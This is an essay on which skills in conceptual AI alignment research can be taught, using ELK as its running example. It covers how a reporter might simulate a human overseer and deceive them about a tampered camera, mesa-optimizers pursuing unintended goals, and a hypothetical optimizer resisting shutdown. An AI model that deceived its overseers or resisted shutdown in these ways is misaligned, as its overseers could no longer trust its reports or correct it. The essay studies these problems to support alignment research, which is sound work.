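# Conceptual alignment research as a set of skills: which parts can be taught

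## Conceptual alignment research and its parts

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, change something and measure how its behaviour shifts. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, definition and mathematics, often because the systems in question do not exist yet and cannot be tested. It produces definitions (of honesty in a machine, for example), arguments about whether some danger is real, proposals for training and overseeing AI systems, counterexamples to those proposals, and theorems. It is an open question whether this work takes one talent or a set of skills, and how much of it can be taught.

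In a 2021 post on a specialist forum, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi distinguished the two kinds of work and noted that their researchers come from different places. Applied work uses programming, machine learning and data science, which universities teach. Conceptual work relied on the few newcomers who had read the forum long enough to orient themselves. The boundary is blurry. One commenter asked where to put software experiments that explore entirely new foundations for AI, and adamShimi answered that the distinction applies to pieces of research, not to researchers.

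In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a sharper definition: research is conceptual when people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, without experimental tests or formal checks such as proof. Einstein's work on relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A commenter on the forum copy of Carlsmith's piece objected that conceptual progress matters a great deal in ordinary science too. That seems right, and it is compatible with the definition, because a biologist may think as abstractly as a philosopher but more often gets to see an answer afterwards. The definition describes the conditions under which people work and leaves open which skills the work takes.

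### Why the skill is hard to observe

Measuring a skill requires a way to tell good work from bad. In conceptual research, Carlsmith writes, people think, argue and come to a view, and the process ends there. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so who counts as a "top expert" depends on who is judging. He does not think the disagreement is total. Analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what makes an argument good even when they reject its conclusion, and something similar may be true in alignment. But judges who agree can all be making the same mistake.

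That possibility is central to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. In the paper, a task is crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a mathematical result, and fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists corrected that error because later experiments and theories exposed it. Alignment researchers cannot count on correcting their errors this way, since the decisive observation would be a deployed system doing something harmful,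 and by then the mistake may be catastrophic. The paper is mainly about handing alignment research to AI systems, but this part of the argument also applies to human researchers.

### The running example: a diamond and a camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its sensors or overseers can be fooled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory.

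"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow what the actuators do, so the AI chooses the actions. It uses a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage the model rates highest. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone, and the footage would still look perfect. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless something in its computation represented the tampering, and in that sense it "knows". The owner wants the AI to report whether the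 diamond is actually there, even when the footage is misleading.

Developers could try to solve this by attaching a question-answering part, the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on harder ones. Two different reporters would pass that training. The "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal representation of the world and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. People are right in every training case, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. Their answers differ only when the footage fools the person, which is the case the owner cares about. If the training answers contain human errors, training favours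 the simulator because it copies those errors.

Solving ELK requires a training strategy that produces an honest reporter regardless of how the predictor represents the world, using close to the amount of compute needed to train the original system. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

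### What each component contributes

A component, here, is one of the skills into which conceptual research ability may be divided. ELK gives an instance of each.

Problem framing is deciding what question to ask and in what terms, before trying to answer it. Christiano and colleagues asked for a strategy that works even in the worst case but only has to handle plain questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Under this framing, one coherent story of how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it, even if the story is unlikely.

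Deconfusion means making a muddled concept clear enough to use in reasoning without talking nonsense. In ELK, the muddled concept is knowledge. Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a case unambiguous, rather than defining knowledge. One such sign is that the AI correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

Formalization replaces an informal idea with mathematical objects and a claim that can be proved or refuted. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts, decisions and rewards. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI's own model makes most probable, given what the AI observes. These definitions are operationalizations, or precise stand-ins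 for vague concepts, and the theorem uses them to make a claim. It covers cases where a training strategy may output any agent that performs optimally in training, and where the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. Training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one, even if every piece of feedback was correct. To reach this precision, the proof assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside much of the mapping problem that ARC saw as the core.

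Producing proposals means devising methods that might solve the problem. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which came out of a public call for solutions, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. One might expect a human simulator's answers to vary less because it draws only on the footage.

Critique is finding the specific way a proposal or argument fails. The flaw in the reward for variety, described on the same page, is that a dishonest reporter can score very well by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that fit the footage.

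Extending a known argument means applying it to a case it did not originally cover. Friedl and colleagues start from Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent that can act optimally however its environment shifts must have learned the environment's true causal structure. Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as given, while Friedl and colleagues ask what follows when training leaves the goal ambiguous. Their answer leads to the impossibility theorem.

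Research taste is judgement about which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing, made before the outcome is known. Christiano and colleagues judged that ELK might contain most of the difficulty of alignment, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and 25% that major progress would come within a year. Four and a half years later, Friedl and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a precise formal framework for the problem, and they did not offer a solution. Grading someone's research taste may therefore take years, and the lack of a solution does not show that the original judgement was bad, since an unsolved problem can be the right one to have worked on.

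Writing includes distillation, which is rewriting an existing idea so that others can understand and use it. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* retells ELK without jargon, as a fable about a king who hides his gold on a remote island and cannot keep the magpies off it. Facilitation is closely related to writing. A facilitator helps someone state an idea by asking for examples and restating it, without adding ideas. If a researcher vaguely sensed that the reporter "will just tell us what we want to hear", a facilitator might ask them to describe a particular robbery and what the camera showed during it.

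There are other ways to cut up the same work. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a first-person guide that uses ELK for its examples, divides theory into four modes:

- working out what one wants to happen in real cases;
- translating that into simple cases;
- stating an algorithm that handles the simple cases;
- looking for cases where the algorithm fails.

According to the guide, researchers do all four at once and should start to worry after about three days on only one. Searching for failures is generally much easier than the rest, because by then the researcher has a precise aim and a precise algorithm to check against it. Christiano and colleagues share many of machine-learning researchers' doubts about feedback in alignment theory, but believe that insisting on counterexamples that could be made precise gives a strong enough signal for real progress.

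These are practitioners' assessments of their own method, and the guide grew largely out of conversations with Christiano, so the two assessments are hardly independent. If they are right, some components are easier to give feedback on than others. A teacher could tell within an afternoon whether a student had broken a proposal, but might never find out whether the student had chosen a good problem.

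### Three tests of separateness

Dividing a task into steps does not show that people have a separate ability for each step. One general ability might drive all of them, which would be more plausible if the same few people were best at every step. Three observations would count against a single general ability.

The simplest test is to look for people who are strong in one component and weak in another, such as a researcher who is good at finding flaws in other people's proposals but never produces a good one. Such cases suggest that the components are separate abilities, but differences in interest or habit could also explain them. For example, someone may seem unable to write a proposal only because they have never tried.

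Another test is to measure many people on several components and see whether the scores correlate weakly. However, noise in the measurements can make the correlation look weaker than it is. Under the standard formula in psychological testing, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If critique and taste truly correlated at 0.8, and each test had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, and two closely related abilities would look fairly distinct. We should expect low reliability where expert judges disagree.

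The last test is to train people in one component and check whether the others change. This is the most informative of the three tests for teaching because it involves an intervention, but it needs measures sensitive enough to detect changes in the untrained components. Its results can also differ from what the correlations suggest. People with large vocabularies tend to do well at arithmetic, yet nobody expects a vocabulary course to improve long division. Components of research might likewise be correlated across people and still need to be taught separately. There is little direct evidence on alignment researchers for any of the three tests, and most of it is self-reported.

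### Four meanings of "teachable"

Suppose a course teaches critique by having students break the proposals in the ELK report. "Critique is teachable" could then mean at least four things:

1. The students improve at the exercise. By the last week they find the flaw in a listed proposal faster than they did in the first.
2. The gain lasts, so that they can still do it a year later without further practice.
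3. The gain transfers to research. Working on a problem the course never touched, they notice the hole in their own draft.
4. The research gets better: more of what they and their colleagues conclude is true, or useful for making AI systems safe.

Each claim is harder to check than the one before it, and one can be true without the next. Skills could transfer without improving research. For example, a student who becomes an excellent critic may talk a colleague out of a rough idea that deserved another month of work. Bowkis and colleagues describe a related failure across a whole research programme, in which people become overconfident that a system is safe because they misjudge how far individually correct results depend on shared assumptions. A course could also raise exercise scores by teaching the quirks of the exercise.

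### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence from alignment researchers consists mostly of first-person accounts, surveys and reports from training programmes. These sources cover the relevant people and work, and they are good for describing how a skill operates. They are poor evidence that teaching had any effect, because programmes select their participants and successful researchers explain their success from memory. The guide to theoretical research, by its own account, describes one way of doing one type of research.

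Alignment has few controlled comparisons of teaching methods, but other fields have them. Their results apply best to alignment when the tasks have the same form, such as finding the gap in a proof or the weak premise in an argument. They apply less well when the original learners could quickly see whether they were right. A study showing that forecasters or doctors improve their judgement by practising with quick feedback mainly supports that kind of practice, and a researcher choosing an alignment problem does not get quick feedback. Philosophy and futurism, which Carlsmith compares with alignment, are closer to it in this respect.

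AI systems are a newer source of evidence about whether these abilities are separate. An experimenter can train a model on one component, test it on the others and repeat the experiment, which is hardly practical with people. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems are likely to make errors that do not resemble human ones. In their example, an AI agent builds a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which tips off the model under test. A model that is strong in critique and weak in taste is therefore evidence about the two tasks, such as which of them people can grade well enough to train on, but only weak evidence about whether the abilities are separate in humans. Human grades of a model's work also need careful interpretation, because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

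## Choosing and framing the problem

Alignment research often starts from a worry rather than a question. For example, a neural network could pass every test its developers give it and still pursue a goal they never intended. Before studying this, a researcher has to decide what "pursuing a goal" means, what they may examine, and what would count as an answer. Problem framing is the process of making these decisions, and one can describe it as a series of steps.

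### From a worry to a question

The researcher starts by writing down several questions that the worry might contain. This one contains at least three:

- Is the network searching for ways to reach a goal, and if so, which goal?
- Which parts of the network stand for things people care about, such as the diamond in ELK?
- What will the network do in situations that its developers cannot stage in advance?

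It then helps to drop a constraint and see which questions get easier. If computing time were unlimited, developers could run the network on every possible input and record what it does, which would answer much of the question about its future behaviour. The questions about its goals and internal parts would stay about as hard, which suggests that limited computing time was never their main difficulty.

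Adding a constraint rules out proposals that only appear to solve the problem. ELK's worst-case requirement, for example, excludes any method that succeeds only if the AI happens to think the way people do. A researcher can also look for the hard part of a problem by collecting failed proposals. If very different proposals keep failing for the same reason, that reason is probably an obstacle any solution must overcome, and researchers should work on it directly.

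A well-framed problem should state its input, its output and a test of success. For example, the input could be a network and its training data, the output could be the network's objective, if it has one, and the test could be whether that answer is right even on inputs unlike the training data. A person can work on that problem for a month and learn something from failing.

### The hypercomputer exercise, and two framings of one worry

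The alignment researcher John Wentworth created an exercise in which participants ignore limits on computing power. He ran it in his part of SERI MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research under mentors, and a participant named Rohan published the instructions in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. Participants imagine a USB stick that runs any program within microseconds, however many steps it takes. They pick one of six tasks, preferably one that seems moderately confusing, and start writing a program for it. They can leave a difficult function empty as long as they think about its inputs and outputs. The exercise is meant to help them notice what still blocks them when computing power is unlimited.

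Two of the six tasks are framings of the worry above. One is to write a program that detects whether a trained network is itself searching for ways to reach some objective, which is called "mesa-optimization", and returns that objective. The other is to write a program that finds the structures in a network that represent human concepts and matches each one to its concept.

Someone who starts on the goal-detecting program can easily get a complete table of the network's behaviour, but many objectives fit the same table. A robot that always takes the left-hand door may want what is behind it, want to avoid what is behind the other door, or want the right-hand prize and be bad at choosing doors. More computing will not show which objective it has. The programmer needs a definition of having an objective, so the next step is research on agency. That research might begin with something simpler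 than a network. Another of Wentworth's tasks is to work out the goals implied by a low-level description of a bacterium.

The concept-finding program has a different problem. It can search every structure in the network for one that is active exactly when the labelled examples contain a diamond, but it may well find several, including one that tracks the diamond and one that tracks whatever looks like a diamond to the person writing the labels. This is the ambiguity between ELK's direct translator and human simulator, and it leads to research on what makes an internal structure represent one thing and not another.

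The choice between these framings matters if the network turns out to be a bundle of habits without a goal. Even a perfect goal detector would then find nothing, though the habits might be dangerous, while the concept finder would still be useful. The framings also overlap, because a goal detector has to report the objective in terms that people understand. A researcher who chooses the question about goals may therefore run into the question about concepts some months later. Spending an hour on pseudocode at the start can reveal this problem sooner.

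### The framing exercise and Hamming questions

Wentworth's framing exercise works in the other direction, from a concept to new places where it applies. In *MATS Models*, his overview of the methods he tried in summer 2022, he asks people to find three examples of stable equilibrium unlike any they have thought of before, and then to ask what the concept suggests is interesting about each. The familiar example is a marble at the bottom of a bowl. A less familiar one might be the queues at two supermarket tills, which stay about equal because shoppers join the shorter one. Calling this an equilibrium raises the questions of what pushes the queues back and how large a disturbance would stop them from returning. The same questions apply to a trained network, where one can ask whether anything pushes its goals back if further training changes them slightly. Wentworth suggests repeating the exercise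 with addition, information channels, optimization, competition and agents.

Wentworth suggests two reasons why looking for unfamiliar examples of a mathematical idea might help. People often fail to use an idea because they do not notice that it applies, and the search may train them to notice. It also leads to borderline cases, which show which parts of the idea are essential. Both reasons are hypotheses, and Wentworth writes that he does not know whether any of his workshops teach a lasting skill, only that people report high value from doing each one once.

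Hamming questions are about which problem to pick. They are named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who asked colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. In Wentworth's programme, participants spent five minutes writing answers to each section of a list of such questions. The next day they used their answers to draft a plan, which they could then present to Wentworth for feedback.

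### What worked for Rohan

Rohan found the Hamming questions very useful overall, though some sections prompted more thoughts than others. He called the framing exercise "pretty good". His cohort did it in pairs, spending ten minutes on each concept. One partner came up with examples while the other played the "duck" (named after the rubber duck that programmers sometimes explain bugs to) and made small comments, such as asking for a more concrete example. The exercise worked much better for some concepts than for others.

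Rohan could not get started on the hypercomputer exercise because he had little sense of what unlimited computing would help with and no concrete idea of how to begin any of the programs. He therefore never reached the obstacles the exercise is supposed to reveal. When Wentworth asked for imaginary measuring instruments that would make alignment easier, Rohan came up with little that interested him. He thought he would have done better after seeing more cases from the history of science in which a new instrument opened up a field. Even after the Hamming questions, he felt unable to make a great plan because he did not know how to divide his time between learning and direct work.

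One reading is that Rohan did well when an exercise supplied the topic or drew on what he already had, and stalled when it assumed a stock of examples or technical ideas that he lacked. Wentworth's reply in the comments partly supports this. He wrote that many exercises probably needed more time and attention than he had given them, and that whether an exercise works for someone depends mostly on their background knowledge and how much they have already thought about alignment. He also wrote that people cannot reliably tell from the list which exercises will help them. Another participant recalled struggling with the same exercises as Rohan. This evidence comes only from two participants and their teacher, and it covers how the sessions felt, not whether anyone later chose better problems.

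### Problem finding among art students

Psychologists have studied a related ability since the 1960s, mostly under the name "problem finding". In the classic study, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi brought 31 art students, one at a time, to a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism. Keith Sawyer, a creativity researcher whom Csikszentmihalyi supervised, describes the study in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Each student had an hour to choose some objects, arrange them and draw them. About half chose quickly and spent the hour developing their first idea. The others handled objects, rearranged them, erased and started again, in some cases for 50 minutes. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi scored this behaviour using measures such as how many objects a student handled and how unusual the chosen ones were. Judges rated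 the second group's drawings as more original.

Five years after graduation the researchers traced 27 of the students, and those who had explored more were having more successful careers. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. *Problem finding in art*, a textbook account from HKU, reports that the researchers traced all 31 students and that about half had given up art. If half is the right baseline, five or six of the 11 would be expected to leave, so the difference is two or three people. The study also could not separate the effect of a skill from the effects of traits that usually accompany it. A student who cared more about art, or could better afford to stay in it, might both explore longer in the studio and stay in art longer afterwards.

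In the wider literature, the correlation between problem finding and creativity is positive but modest. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, 2016), later published as *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018), pooled 196 correlations from 40 studies with 6,649 participants. The average correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), so problem finding scores account for roughly 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in creativity scores. For tasks in science and mathematics, the closest to alignment, the correlation was 0.16.

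Even these numbers are uncertain. Nearly 99% of the variation between results can't be explained by sampling error, so the average combines studies that disagree. One of the pooled correlations was 0.99, from a sample of 2,636 people, and without it the average falls to 0.196. The analysis treats all 196 correlations as separate results, although another study supplied 40 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval suggests. The art study contributed four correlations between 0.13 and 0.54, and the two lower ones are statistically compatible with zero. Bouchard and Drauden, who used a similar method in 1976, got values from −0.45 to 0.65. Results may differ partly because researchers are measuring different things. Abdulla and Cramond (2019) counted at least 13 terms for finding a problem across 199 articles, although Abdulla's analysis found no significant difference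 between results under different labels.

### Has anyone trained it?

Abdulla's meta-analysis cannot show whether problem finding can be taught, because it used only the pre-intervention measurements from the experiments it included. But other researchers have trained people in problem finding or prompted them to do it, and measured the result.

Vernon and Hocking, in *Thinking hats and good men*, gave 100 people a problem and three minutes to restate it in as many ways as they could. Participants randomly assigned to either of two questioning techniques produced more restatements than those assigned to none. Wang, Horng and colleagues gave managers 12 hours of training in creative problem solving. Twenty-two managers who worked on a business case after the training produced more definitions of the problem than 22 others who worked on it before being trained. Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel (2018),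 in *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*, found that student teams that worked on defining a real-world problem generated more original ideas than teams that did not, with less conflict and more satisfaction.

So people can learn to produce more framings, or can do it when told to. That is improvement at the exercise, the weakest of the four meanings of "teachable". The result for student teams goes a little further, because the better ideas came in a later stage of the work. A researcher with twenty framings of a worry still has to pick one, and none of these experiments tested whether people pick research problems that turn out well.

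*Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners' Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes* (Ran, Cai and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies in which learners made up mathematics problems. Their mathematics improved by 0.53 standard deviations relative to comparison groups, and by more when teachers supplied example problems, which fits Rohan's wish for more examples. But the studies measured how well learners learned mathematics, not how good their problems were. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) reviewed five decades of creativity training and also found an effect of 0.53 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced it to about 0.3. The median study had 53 participants, and fewer than one in ten was large enough to detect an effect of that size reliably.

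A test of Wentworth's exercises could borrow its design from *Training in creative problem solving*, a field experiment in the engineering department of a large industrial company. It compared 16 people who received the training with 16 who received a placebo and 13 who received neither, both right after the training and once they were back at work. An alignment version would need more people, because a comparison between two groups of 16 will usually detect a difference only if it is about a full standard deviation. A year later, judges who don't know who had the training would also need to rate the questions participants are working on.

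### Is framing the scarce skill?

Some people in alignment, including the organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar, think framing is now the skill most worth training. They argue that AI systems are improving fastest on well-specified problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and already solve research-level problems in mathematics. If machines can answer well-posed questions, progress depends on whoever can pose them. People who cannot frame a problem themselves will also struggle to judge a framing that an AI gives them. Bowkis and colleagues' distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks gives this some support, since choosing a question is among the fuzziest tasks in research. But the argument infers that people are better at framing from how developers train AI systems. Testing that would require directly comparing framings by people and by AI systems, and showing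 that people will stay better would require further evidence.

Others expect good framings to emerge from work on narrow problems. Caspar Oesterheld's account of his own narrow projects suggests this, as does the history of the transistor, which Wentworth retells from the writer Jason Crawford. Researchers noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, built a theory to explain it, and made a device based on the theory. The device did not behave as predicted, which gave them their next question. In conceptual research, a counterexample or a failed proof can serve a similar purpose. Even the art students explored while handling the objects and charcoal.

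The two views are compatible, since framing could be the scarcest skill and still be one that people mostly pick up while doing something else. They disagree about what a newcomer should do first. Rohan's experience slightly favours starting with a narrow project, because he stalled on open prompts for lack of material to think with. But a narrow project comes with somebody else's framing built in. A student who spends a year improving a goal detector may never ask whether the network has goals, because the daily work doesn't require it.

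## Clearing up a confused concept

A goal detector needs a definition of "goal", but people often change what they mean by the word from one sentence to the next. Arguments that rely on it then go wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Deconfusion is the work of repairing such concepts.

### Where the term comes from

The term "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for mathematical work on alignment. In *2018 Update*, a post he wrote with other MIRI staff, Nate Soares (2018) defined it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

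Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians worked out after 1700. Mathematicians now compare infinite collections by pairing off their members. An endless list with eight items added still pairs off with the original list, so 8 plus infinity can equal infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, so it can't be subtracted from both sides. Soares did not think he was as good a mathematician as the best of 1700, but he could think about infinity more coherently than they could, because one person can clear up a concept and pass it on to others.

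Soares judged MIRI's own results by this standard. One of them, logical induction, assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. He cared less about the algorithm than about the fact that he and his colleagues could not have written down any theory of the subject a few years earlier. He also noted that such results usually sound obvious once someone states them. That makes them hard to publish and presumably makes the skill hard to learn by reading, since a student sees the finished idea but not the confusion that came before it.

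The word "deconfusion" soon spread beyond MIRI. *Deconfusion* (Abram Demski, 2021) gives it a narrow sense, the branch of alignment research that Soares described, and a broad sense that applies to any subject. adamShimi argued for the broad sense. He noticed that people used the word for either fundamental theory or distillation, and he thought neither use was quite right. To him, deconfusion means explaining a confusing idea in terms of better-understood ones, with some application in mind. The application can be anything, even satisfying curiosity, but it determines which version of the concept is worth finding. So someone who wants to make today's neural networks safer can need deconfusion as much as someone who wants a theory of agency. He excludes the ordinary confusion of someone who has a good textbook but hasn't read it yet.

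### A worked case: "optimizer"

When Soares wrote the update, he said he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense if pressed on what "optimization" meant. His usage came partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at MIRI, who measured a process's optimization power by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. By that measure, a program that finds good settings for a neural network and a missile that finds an aircraft are doing the same kind of thing.

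*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) used a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for anything, so it is not an optimizer. The paper was about mesa-optimization, where a trained network is itself an optimizer. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, another part of the same work, says there is no general, precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to tell whether a given network qualifies.

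Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He agreed about bottle caps but thought the definition also left out much more powerful things. He lined up cases between the bottle cap and a system everyone would call an agent.

| System | Uses feedback to steer? | Searches among options? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Plant | Yes, in complicated ways | No |
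| Guided missile | Yes, with a simple model of the target's position | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes, since every move affects the game | Yes |

The two columns differ in the middle three rows. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, yet nothing in it appears to represent a goal or compare plans. Demski therefore split the concept into selection and control. Selection means generating options, scoring them and returning the best, so that only the final output matters. Control means having one attempt in the world, where every action counts and changes what is possible next. *Control vs Selection* illustrates control with a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards the heat, and selection with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, so that you can check each one for the target.

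A network that does no internal search is not an optimizer under the strict definition, but it could still have a goal that conflicts with ours. This is easy to miss when "optimizer" is the only term, and the split makes it clear. Demski argues that a network might push hard towards some outcome without planning, as a plant or thermostat does, and be severely misaligned. Such a network would not carry out an explicitly planned betrayal, but it could still do damage.

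Separating selection from control also prevents a second mistaken inference. A chess program does both, since it selects moves inside a model of the game in order to control a real game. An AI that is very good at finding plans that score well in its own model may still fail to achieve those results in the world, because the model may be wrong. Demski sees the failure to separate the two as confusing the map with the territory.

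He then tried to say exactly where the line falls, and rejected one criterion after another:

- Selection might be the case where the system can evaluate each option perfectly. But the usual method for training neural networks works with noisy evaluations, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- Selection might be the case where earlier choices do not affect later ones. But consider a gambler facing a row of slot machines whose odds never change. The gambler's choices do not affect the machines, yet every pull wins or loses real money, so Demski counts this as control.
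- Selection might be the case where only the end result matters. He thought this was the best attempt, but evolution by natural selection seems to be selection even though it never stops to hand over a result.

The last counterexample is open to doubt. A comment on *Selection vs Control* points out that evolution can only modify existing organisms, and that an organism's fitness depends on what evolved before it, so evolution doesn't fit much of Demski's own description of selection. Demski finally considered whether "selection" and "control" describe different ways of analysing a system instead of different systems, but he ended the post still "somewhat confused".

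One author of the mesa-optimization work welcomed the distinction in the same comments. He said that he and his co-authors had focused on search partly because he expected a searching system to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, while a controller might just stop working. He had fairly low confidence in this. He also accepted that behaviour is what causes the damage, and said they had been unable to find a definition based on behaviour alone. The exchange brought out an assumption behind the existing definition that people could now argue about, but it did not produce a better definition.

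### Asking for an example

Two of Wentworth's techniques train parts of this process. The first, in *MATS Models*, is to keep a typical example in mind. Participants read the abstract of a technical paper from a field they do not know. After every sentence, they sketch a concrete example of what they think it is about, guessing where they have to rather than looking everything up. A partner complains that the example is not concrete enough. In a second version, one person explains an abstract idea and the other keeps demanding examples. Wentworth writes that approximately 100% of people are not annoying enough in the partner's role, so he tells them to overdo it.

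The exercise comes from a habit of the physicist Richard Feynman. When mathematicians described a theorem to him, he built an object in his head that met each condition as they stated it. If the conclusion was not true of his object, he told them the theorem was false.

Suppose someone says, "Training may produce an optimizer. An optimizer will resist being switched off, because it can't reach its goal if it is off." After the first sentence, a partner asks for an example, and the speaker offers a chess program. After the second, the partner asks how the chess program resists. It doesn't, because it searches only board positions, and none of them includes a power switch. Without noticing, the speaker had moved from a chess program to something that plans in the real world. Each sentence might be true of some system, but the argument needs both to be true of the same system.

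The exercise catches sentences that don't correspond to any example, and arguments whose example changes halfway through. It is less good at catching an example that is too convenient. Someone who only pictures a chess program will not discover that plants are a problem for the definition. As a remedy, a commenter on adamShimi's work proposes using at least three cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing.

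### Asking what kind of thing it is

The other technique is a question that facilitators ask in Wentworth's workshop on turning intuitions into conjectures. Whenever something important comes up, the facilitator asks the speaker to name it and give its "type signature", a programming term for what a function takes in and gives out. A word counter, for example, takes in a text and gives out a number.

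The question quickly separates Demski's two concepts. A selector takes in a set of options and a way to score them, and returns one option. A controller takes in a stream of sensor readings and produces a stream of actions. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* makes the same point and adds that a selector chooses values for variables in some model, while a thermostat need not have a model. The question "what objective does it represent?" makes sense for a selector but may have no answer for a controller.

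The question also helps to find missing inputs. If someone calls a policy "optimal", asking what it takes to work that out will reveal a scoring rule that the speaker never mentioned.

However, two things can have the same type signature and still differ in the way that matters. ELK's direct translator and human simulator both take the predictor's internal state and a question and return an answer, so asking for types would not distinguish them. Asking for an example would, if someone thought of a case where the camera shows something false. The two techniques therefore seem to work best together.

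### Does a clear concept need mathematics?

Soares uses an example from the history of science to argue for formalization. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about electromagnetism but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations, which the field could then build on quickly.

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, adamShimi warns against formalizing too fast. A researcher who is tired of vague arguments writes down an improvised definition, enjoys being back in mathematics, and studies the definition instead of the idea it was meant to capture. He had done this himself with "goal-directedness", as Wentworth pointed out to him. He also warns against judging a definition by whether it is elegant, general or mathematically deep. In his experience, most successful cases need only basic objects such as graphs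 and probability distributions. But he advises people trained in philosophy or most social sciences to try building more mathematical models.

A commenter disagreed with part of this, arguing that a fully cleared-up concept almost by definition has a natural formal version. In the commenter's view, writing that version down checks whether someone understands the concept as well as they think, and failing to produce one is a warning sign. adamShimi agreed that a completely clear concept should be expressible as a model or a program, but he argued that partial clarity is already useful and that many of the field's valuable ideas, such as deception, have never got further than that. They still disagree about how much to worry about stopping at partial clarity.

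The optimizer case partly supports both adamShimi and the commenter. Demski's distinction exposed the bad inference from "no search" to "no goal" even though he had no formal statement of it, as adamShimi would expect. But every attempt to draw a precise boundary failed, and Demski said he was still confused, as the commenter would predict. Selection and control each have a formal version, and only the boundary between them lacks one. Selection is picking the highest-scoring member of a set, and engineers have a mature mathematics of control. The stricter definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* also shows that a concept can become more precise without becoming adequate, since it was clear about search but left out the plant.

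I would not put much weight on the commenter's "almost by definition", though, because it makes the claim hard to refute, since any concept that resists formalization can count as not fully cleared up yet. Formalizing a concept also does not settle every question about it. Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation is a standard example of successful deconfusion, but adamShimi notes that later work at MIRI challenged some of its assumptions.

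### Can people learn to do this?

In Soares's story about infinity, a student learns a concept that someone else had already cleared up. Teaching of this kind is called conceptual-change instruction, and science education has a large literature on it. For example, many students expect a ball whirled on a string to keep curving after the string breaks. The teacher asks them to predict the path, shows them that the ball flies off in a straight line, and then introduces the concept of motion that explains it. Because physicists know the answers, researchers can give the same questions before and after to a class taught this way and a class taught as usual, and compare the results.

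No teacher knows the correct way to understand "optimizer", and no demonstration settles the question. A student who learns Demski's distinction has learned one result but may still be unable to draw the next distinction alone. Success at correcting students' wrong ideas about motion would therefore not show that the same teaching produces people who can clear up open concepts.

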